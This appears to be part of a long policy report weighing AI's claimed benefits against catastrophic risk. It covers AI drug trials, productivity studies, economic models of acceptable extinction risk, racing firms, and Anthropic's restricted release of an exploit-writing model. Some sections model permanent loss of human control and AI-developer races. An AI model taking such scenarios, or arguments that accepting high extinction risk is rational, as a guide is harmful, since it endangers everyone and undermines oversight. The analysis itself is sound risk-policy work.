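By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The tracker also gives the FDA's rough success rates for the three phases of human trials. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass phase 2, which tests for signs that the drug works, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass phase 3, which tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients. At these rates, a new drug has a 6% to 7% chance of passing all three.

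Few AI drugs have reached trials. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that those that have tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. An advantage also matters least in phase 1. If every AI drug passed that phase but then did no better than other drugs, the overall chance of success would rise to only 8% to 10%. Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would double the overall chance.

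| Drug and condition | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Phase 2, 259 patients, 12 weeks, against a placebo | Severity fell by at least 75% in about two-thirds of patients on the two highest doses, and in 6% on placebo |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Phase 3, against Sotyktu, an existing pill | Zasocitinib did better |
| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | Phase 2, 71 patients, 12 weeks, against a placebo | Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo |
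| VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS | Early-stage trial | Did not progress further |

Zasocitinib, from the Japanese company Takeda, is closest to approval. Armstrong and colleagues reported its phase 2 results in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2024. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it beat Sotyktu in June 2026. This result is especially useful because comparing a drug with the best similar pill, unlike comparing it with a placebo, comes close to measuring its counterfactual benefit. The FDA expects to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

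But zasocitinib is weak evidence for building more powerful general models. Nimbus discovered it using physics simulations and machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether it should count as an AI drug. Takeda agreed to buy the drug in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so today's frontier models had no part in its discovery.

Rentosertib fits the label better because Insilico Medicine used specialized AI both to choose its target protein and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a trial of the drug in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The trial mainly tested safety. Only 18 patients received the highest dose and 17 received the placebo, so the estimates are very imprecise. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't yet show that the drug helps patients.

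According to figures Bilodeau cites, drug development can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. The three phases of clinical trials alone take roughly two to six years. If an AI designed a perfect cancer drug tomorrow, the drug might therefore reach patients near the end of five years, the shortest period Amodei gives.

Amodei replied to this objection in his 2024 essay, arguing that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the effect. He has a point, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show it. Regulators can also move fast when a treatment is clearly effective, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines. But a trial of 300 people will probably miss a side effect that harms one person in 1,000, however well the drug works. A larger effect also can't shorten the wait to learn whether a drug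 prevents a disease that takes ten years to develop.

Even after a drug is approved, patients benefit only if doctors prescribe it and health systems or patients pay for it. To get approval, the company must prove to regulators that the drug works, which AI developers do not have to do for their models.

### Reported gains that needed checking

Much of the evidence that AI speeds up work comes from users' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

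This result is often cited against AI, but it was soon out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a larger follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they might have to work without AI, and those who benefited most were the most likely to do so.

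The first trial is therefore a good reason to doubt people's own estimates of their gains, including the scientists' estimate of seven hours, but it is weak evidence about how useful today's models are.

A supposedly randomized study can also be unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on AI in materials science, claiming that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. According to the paper, those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. If true, these results would have been some of the best evidence that AI speeds up research in the physical world.

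*A new golden age of discovery* (2024), Google DeepMind's case for AI in science, linked to a study that Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) also mentioned. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the study, and Quanta added an editor's note to its article quoting that statement.

Without reliable data, the paper is not evidence for or against the claim that AI is useful in materials science. The episode does show how quickly a welcome result can spread before anyone outside has checked the data. A developer who wants to use a study to justify a serious risk should let independent researchers examine the underlying records.

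Even sound trials can disagree, because the benefit depends on how people use the AI. Researchers reported three randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most (Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*).
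- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the Khan Academy learning website with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those it produces without one. Students seldom used the tutor (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*).
- At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, in a comparison of sections of the same course taught by 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*).

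AI tutors would look very successful to a reader shown only the first trial, and harmful to one shown only the third. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Sierra Leone teachers built the tutor into their lessons, though the countries, students and products also differed. A more capable model would not have helped much in Tennessee, because students there rarely opened the tutor they had.

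### Forecasters who expected too little

Doubt can also go too far. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
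|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
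| AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row had all published at leading AI conferences, and their forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he gave such a result only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

One mistake he describes bears on surrogate measures. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, so the benchmark was a good early sign of what was coming, even though it was only a surrogate.

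de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar change of mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting contest. He works with a company that makes such agents, but the contest's rankings are public.

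The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to expect their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months. Stretching Amodei's forecast of five to ten years in the same way gives five to thirty. This is only a rough guide, because Todd was judging short forecasts about AI, not long ones about medicine. Still, even if the benefits took three times as long as forecast, that would be very different from their never arriving.

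The forecasters were too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do but fairly accurate about how slowly it would change the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Amodei's forecast depends on both AI's capabilities and the speed of wider change. The record therefore supports discounting his forecast only slightly for doubt about whether the models will become capable enough, and more for doubt about laboratories, trials and health systems. The larger discount should shrink if AI drugs start to succeed in phase 2 and phase 3 trials more often than other drugs.

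Too much doubt about these benefits could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. Suppose a new model had a 10% chance of making treatments that prevent a tenth of those deaths available a year earlier. Delaying the model by a year would then lead to 600,000 more deaths in expectation. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a small chance of a medical revolution deserves serious weight, and why longer lives matter so much in economists' models of acceptable risk.

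### Which benefits need more capable general models?

Even if AI transforms medicine, this may not justify building the next frontier model. Some of the benefits could come from specialized AI, which does one kind of task, or from existing general models, and both may be safer.

Specialized AI has the stronger record so far. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. RFdiffusion can design proteins that attach to a chosen target, and specialized tools helped produce the drugs zasocitinib and rentosertib. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and found that scientists used such models about as much as they used AI coding assistants.

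A model that only predicts protein shapes can't break into computer systems or resist human control. A narrow model can still be dangerous in its own field, as when MegaSyn's developers made it design toxic molecules, but its dangers are easier to list and test for than those of a system that can attempt almost anything. Governments could also fund specialized models for neglected diseases directly, as Lu and Lewis proposed, without waiting for a general model to become profitable.

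The best argument for general models is that specialized tools can do only a small part of scientific work. A specialized model needs suitable training data, and for many complex experiments nobody has collected enough. A general model can read the literature, write code, compare explanations and suggest what to measure next. Codreanu and colleagues found that the two kinds of model complement each other, with general models handling analysis, coding and writing while specialized ones make predictions and generate data. OpenAI's first protein experiment also used both. A ban on general models would therefore make specialized ones less useful.

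Existing general models already do much of this work, however, so the case for the next one depends on what it could do that they can't. If scientists avoid using AI on their hardest problems because today's models aren't capable enough, a more capable model could be extremely valuable. The mathematical results support this view, since AI went from failing at famous open problems to solving them within about two years. But if the hardest problems are hard because scientists lack data, laboratory time or patients, a more capable model would mostly make the backlog longer. The survey suggests this is true of much experimental science. The value of more capability probably varies by field, and the case for it is stronger for explaining a poorly understood disease than for finding another psoriasis pill.

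Amodei could reply that a capable enough AI would remove these bottlenecks too, by inventing better instruments, designing experiments that need fewer animals and running automated laboratories. This is the best reason to think that experience with weaker models is a poor guide to what stronger ones could do. It is also the hardest part of the forecast to test in advance, because it depends on abilities that nobody has yet observed. It deserves some weight, but less than a benefit that has already reached clinical trials.

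The extra benefit of a new model is the time it saves beyond what existing AI already saves. Suppose a drug takes four years to reach human trials and six more to get through them. Existing AI cuts the first stage to two years, and a more capable model would cut it to one. The new model would save only one year, although its developer could claim that AI saves three. If a specialized model could also save that one year, the new general model would not speed up drug development any further.

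Developers could measure this difference by giving similar research teams the same laboratory budget and the best specialized tools, then randomly choosing which teams also get the new general model and which get the previous one. After a year, independent scientists could compare how many drug candidates from each group worked in animals. Success in animals would still be a surrogate for a cure, but a much closer one than a benchmark score or a survey of expectations.

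## How much catastrophic risk a benefit could justify: the economic models

Even if a developer could show that a new model would make everyone much richer or add decades to their lives, somebody would still have to decide how large a risk of extinction those benefits could justify. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate a limit. Their answers range from close to zero to more than 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about what people gain, whose lives count and what would happen without the AI.

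### A one-time gamble

The simplest model involves one decision, whether to use a new AI system. Using it kills everyone with probability d and otherwise permanently multiplies everyone's consumption (the value of the goods and services they use) by G. If people don't use it, nothing changes.

Economists compare a risk of death with a rise in income by using utility, a number for how good life is at each level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year helps as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. If death has a utility of zero and life today has a utility of v, then life after a successful gamble that multiplies consumption by G has a utility of v + ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm.

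In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) takes v to be about 6, meaning that a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption. He starts from an American estimate of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That comes to $250,000 per year of life, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

The gamble is worth taking if its expected utility is at least as high as the utility of refusing:

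(1 − d) × (v + ln G) ≥ v

Solving for d gives the largest acceptable risk:

d = ln G ÷ (v + ln G)

If consumption doubles, ln G is 0.693, and the limit is 0.693 ÷ 6.693, or 10.4%.

This calculation assumes that consumption is certain to double if everyone survives. If the benefit has only a 25% chance of arriving, and life otherwise goes on as before, the expected gain falls to a quarter of 0.693, or 0.173. The limit becomes 0.173 ÷ 6.173, or 2.8%.

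Suppose the benefit is certain again, but a riskless alternative would deliver 80% of the gain in log consumption. Consumption would then rise by 74% without the risky system. Refusing the gamble now has a utility of 6 + 0.555, so taking it adds only 0.139, and the limit is 0.139 ÷ 6.693, or 2.1%. The alternative cuts the limit by four-fifths, even though the risky system would still do everything its developer said. If the benefit is uncertain as before, and the alternative delivers 80% of whatever the risky system would have delivered, the limit is about 0.6%.

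### When extra income matters less

Under logarithmic utility, a large enough rise in consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, because ln G can grow without limit. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies.

Economists use a number called risk aversion to describe how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. When it is 2, the utility of a successful gamble is 7 − 1/G, where G is the factor by which consumption grows. The 7 is chosen to keep the value of life today, when G is 1, at 6. Doubling consumption adds 0.5 to utility, and doubling it again adds 0.25. Utility never rises above 7, however rich people become.

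The gain is now 1 − 1/G, so the largest acceptable risk is (1 − 1/G) ÷ (7 − 1/G). If consumption doubles, this is 0.5 ÷ 6.5, or 7.7%. As consumption grows without limit, 1/G approaches zero and the largest acceptable risk approaches 1 ÷ 7, or 14.3%.

| What the gamble offers | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles | 10.4% | 7.7% |
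| A 25% chance that consumption doubles | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Consumption doubles, but a riskless alternative would raise it by 74% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Consumption rises tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Unlimited consumption | Anything below 100% | 14.3% |

The limit also depends on how rich people already are. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average could accept a 16.7% risk to double their consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average could accept only 3.7%. Jones also expects poor people to be more willing to take the risk than rich people. A developer therefore has a weaker case for taking a catastrophic risk if its product mainly enriches people who are already comfortable.

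The model leaves out ordinary economic growth, longer lives, disasters short of extinction and any other dangers that AI might remove. It also assumes that the choice is now or never, although waiting might make the AI safer. The number of people and the length of the future cancel out, because both the gain and the loss affect everyone for ever. They would not cancel out if the AI only brought forward a benefit that would have come anyway.

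### Jones's two models

In Jones's first model, society can run the AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as the risk multiplied by v is smaller than the growth rate. At first v is 6, so the product is 6%, which is less than 10%. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more, so v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

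With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says that he made up both risk figures and that either could be right. The best decision can therefore change from 40 years of use to none because of a difference in risk that nobody can currently measure.

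Jones's second model adds ordinary growth and longer lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, and it may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200. Society takes the risk of extinction once, at the start. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking in each case.

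| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption justifies a 7.1% risk, half the 14.3% in the one-time gamble. The whole difference comes from ordinary growth. People would have become much richer even without the AI, so the AI accounts for only part of the improvement.

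### Why longer lives change the answer

With risk aversion of 2, higher consumption can raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7 at most. A longer life adds whole years, which are also what extinction takes away, so Jones describes the two as "in the same units". In his formula, faster growth alone justifies a 4.9% risk, while doubling lifespans with growth still at 2% justifies a risk of about 26%.

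This makes the medical evidence far more important than forecasts of economic growth. Jones assumes that the death rate will certainly halve if humanity survives. If there were only a 25% chance of that, the 29.0% limit would fall to about 12%, even if 10% growth were guaranteed. If specialized medical AI could safely deliver four-fifths of the fall in death rates, the limit would be about 11%. Both limits still allow large risks, so a real prospect of much longer lives would be a serious argument for going ahead.

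Jones's limits may be too high for another reason. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. As he acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out spending on safety, and notes that it may be best to delay using the AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk.

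### Bostrom's case against a long delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for more than two decades. Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today might rationally accept a very high risk to get it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die without a medical revolution.

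Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If d is the probability that launching it causes extinction, then launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − d) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any d below 97.1%.

The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%. It also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's assumptions give a limit of about 44%.

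Doubt about whether the benefit will arrive makes surprisingly little difference. If there were only a 25% chance of 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise kept their 40 years, the highest justifiable risk of killing everyone would still be 89%. Even with a 1% chance, it would be 25%. The most likely fault in a calculation that justifies such a large risk for such a small chance is how it values very long lives. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this only mildly in a later version.

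*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then considers developing superintelligence after a delay, instead of only now or never. Safety research lowers the risk during the delay, but people also die while they wait. The paper's tables give the delay that maximises life expectancy, without discounting for time.

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
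|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom's formula ends a delay once further waiting would lose more life than it saves, so even a delay that sounds cautious can leave a large risk of extinction. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the risk is still about 19% when the delay ends. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, the risk at that point is about 3%.

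Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could study the real system and use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, then slow down as researchers solve the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Safety tests would improve the decision further by letting developers launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

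A pause could also go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary halt might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. Bostrom therefore says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

He says that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch it, because most of them would still be alive by then. The case for hurrying is therefore weaker if narrower medical AI can achieve much of that slowing.

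### Future generations and the discount rate

Bostrom's calculation explicitly counts only people alive today. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would remove only a tiny part of humanity's possible future, whereas extinction would end it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two results are compatible because they count different people.

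Suppose, in the one-time gamble, that consumption will double anyway in ten years, with no risk, and using the AI now would only bring the doubling forward. The gain is then ten years of higher consumption, but the whole future is still at risk. With logarithmic utility, the limit on acceptable risk is 10.4% multiplied by the share of the future's value that falls in those ten years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that share is 26%, so the limit is 2.7%. The limit falls to 1.0% at a discount rate of 1%, and to 0.1% at a rate of 0.1%.

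Anyone who gives future generations nearly equal weight should therefore accept almost no extra risk to get a benefit sooner. This conclusion applies to many benefits that developers describe, such as a cure that slower or safer research would eventually produce. But an earlier cure also saves people who would have died waiting, and this example leaves them out.

If AI also lengthens lives, lowering the discount rate can raise the acceptable risk instead of reducing it. With risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for AI that brings infinite consumption. If the AI also doubles lifespans, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too. The 91.2% figure is so high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. With fewer deaths, the population grows faster for ever, which adds vastly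 more future people, and their welfare is barely discounted. In another of his examples, the population levels off, and doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

Concern for the future doesn't always favour waiting, since humanity could also die out from a cause that AI might have prevented. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching advanced AI against the continuing risk of other catastrophes, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept more, which is consistent with the gap between Bostrom's two answers. Binder calls the figure of a few percent speculative, and it depends on how likely the other catastrophes are.

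### Learning before it is too late to turn back

The case for taking a risk changes if people can learn about the danger before they commit themselves. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. In the model, society should usually adopt such a technology slowly at first and speed up later.

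In one example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The estimated chance falls as years pass without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If a disaster does strike, half the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and each of those suffers damage worth one to five times its output.

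A more productive technology should spread more slowly, contrary to the common argument that larger benefits always justify more haste. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the best plan reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. One reason is that the harm from misuse grows with the technology's power. Another is that faster growth makes the future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

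The result reverses when the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, so that faster growth justifies faster adoption. The model therefore supports early adoption in some uses, such as office software, and late adoption in others, such as critical infrastructure. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Unregulated companies would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

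Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. If people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it, some early adoption is worth more. Bostrom goes further and expects safety progress to be fastest only once the dangerous system exists. Acemoglu and Lensman also model damage that society survives, but nobody could learn from extinction. Slow adoption would not help if the main danger came from building an AI model rather than from using it.

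The 40-year and 60-year figures are illustrative and already look out of date for AI, which has spread much faster. The argument for learning first is still strong wherever a decision is hard to reverse, provided someone uses the delay to learn.

### What racing companies would accept

In all these calculations, someone chooses on behalf of society. Several economics papers from 2026 instead examine how much risk competing companies would take. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each earn more as their own technology advances and less as their rival's does. Advancing the technology also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

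In this model, a firm whose rival isn't advancing continues as long as the percentage increase in its profits from further progress exceeds the added risk. This is Jones's rule with v equal to 1 instead of 6, because the firm counts only its own lost profits. If a year of progress raised both the firm's profits and everyone's consumption by 10%, the firm would accept a yearly risk of up to 10%, but society should accept no more than 1.7%. A company's willingness to proceed is therefore poor evidence that the benefits justify the risk to everyone else. Real executives also care about their own lives and other people's, which should make them more cautious than the model assumes.

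Competition can make matters worse. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out slowly, or if neither trusts the other to act rationally, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also give each firm a reason to wait for its rival to stop first.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady pace. When risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they hold back without a government order. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, while hidden capabilities make it harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Trouble arises when the risk is too low to make profit-seeking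 firms hold back but too high for society.

The number of competitors may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed.

Companies could also reduce risk without delaying new capabilities by moving computing power from serving customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The catastrophe it considers is a permanent loss of human control during the 18 months in which AI overtakes the best human experts. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75%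 to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal use.

These probabilities come from judgments about risk, not measurements, but the trade is still a useful test of a developer's case. Someone who says the benefits justify a 25% risk should explain why avoiding two months of reduced service is worth 11 percentage points of that risk. Gan also finds that taking the computing power from capability research sometimes sacrifices less than taking it from customer service. This is true if the laboratory already uses most of its computing power for purposes other than serving customers, as one leading company appears to, judging by its 2026 accounts.

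### The people who did not agree to the gamble

A gamble can have a positive expected value and still wrong the people forced to take it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström accepts that AI offers far more than five minutes. But its risks are unknown and could kill billions of people, who, unlike the taxi passengers, have not been asked whether they accept them.

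Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2%, partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his, but thinks current risks are far above it. He warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 35 releases.

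In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He wants that consent to come through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think every person should have a veto, as a patient does in medicine, because that would stop almost any large project. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

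Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak because a patient decides whether to have an operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Even if Bostrom's calculation showed that the average person would live longer, the company would not have people's permission to act on their behalf.

Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy majority that voted to wait would be deciding for people who might die before the treatment arrived, which is a good reason to give those people's interests extra weight. But a launch would expose everyone to a new danger, while a delay would leave those people facing a danger they already have.

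A majority vote would not satisfy Hansson's principle that each person has a right not to be put at risk, because people who voted against the risk would still face it. It would still be fairer than leaving the choice to a few executives. Voters would need to know how strong the evidence for the benefits was, which safer alternatives existed, and whether they were accepting a 2% risk once or with every new model.

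## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose main benefit and main danger came from the same ability. The model was very good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. A software company could use these skills to repair its flaws before anyone attacked, but a criminal could use them to attack before the flaws were repaired.

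Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It promised to report publicly within 90 days.

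British government testing supported the company's claim of danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic claimed in *Claude Project Glasswing* that the restricted release would give defenders "a head start". It expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some might release them without safeguards. Attackers could not exploit any flaw that defenders had repaired by then.

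Four kinds of evidence bear on this claim: how many flaws defenders found, how many they fixed, how long repairs took and how many attacks the repairs prevented. Only the last measures the benefit people care about. The number of flaws found is a weak surrogate for it, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that nobody repairs, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help any attacker who stole it.

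### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported the flaws it found to the people who maintain each project's code. It publishes running totals on a dashboard, which include flaws found by other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the first totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

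| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched (repaired) | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%. But the number of unpatched flaws tripled, because reports arrived about six times as fast as patches. At the average pace between those two dates, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, since some reports are mistaken, Anthropic may miss some patches, and maintainers will decide some flaws are not worth fixing.

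Most of the findings are probably real. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94%. The delay comes from people having to check each flaw, report it and write a repair that doesn't break something else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic says some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This probably understates the repair time, because the average can include only flaws already patched. When Anthropic published the figure, 455 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched.

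Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger when the project was nearly five months old. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claims about thousands of "serious" flaws are therefore very uncertain unless a person has confirmed the ratings.

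The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses the trust problem by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that it did not change the details. But outsiders cannot use the fingerprints to work out why two of Anthropic's own totals disagree.

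### How many attacks did the repairs prevent?

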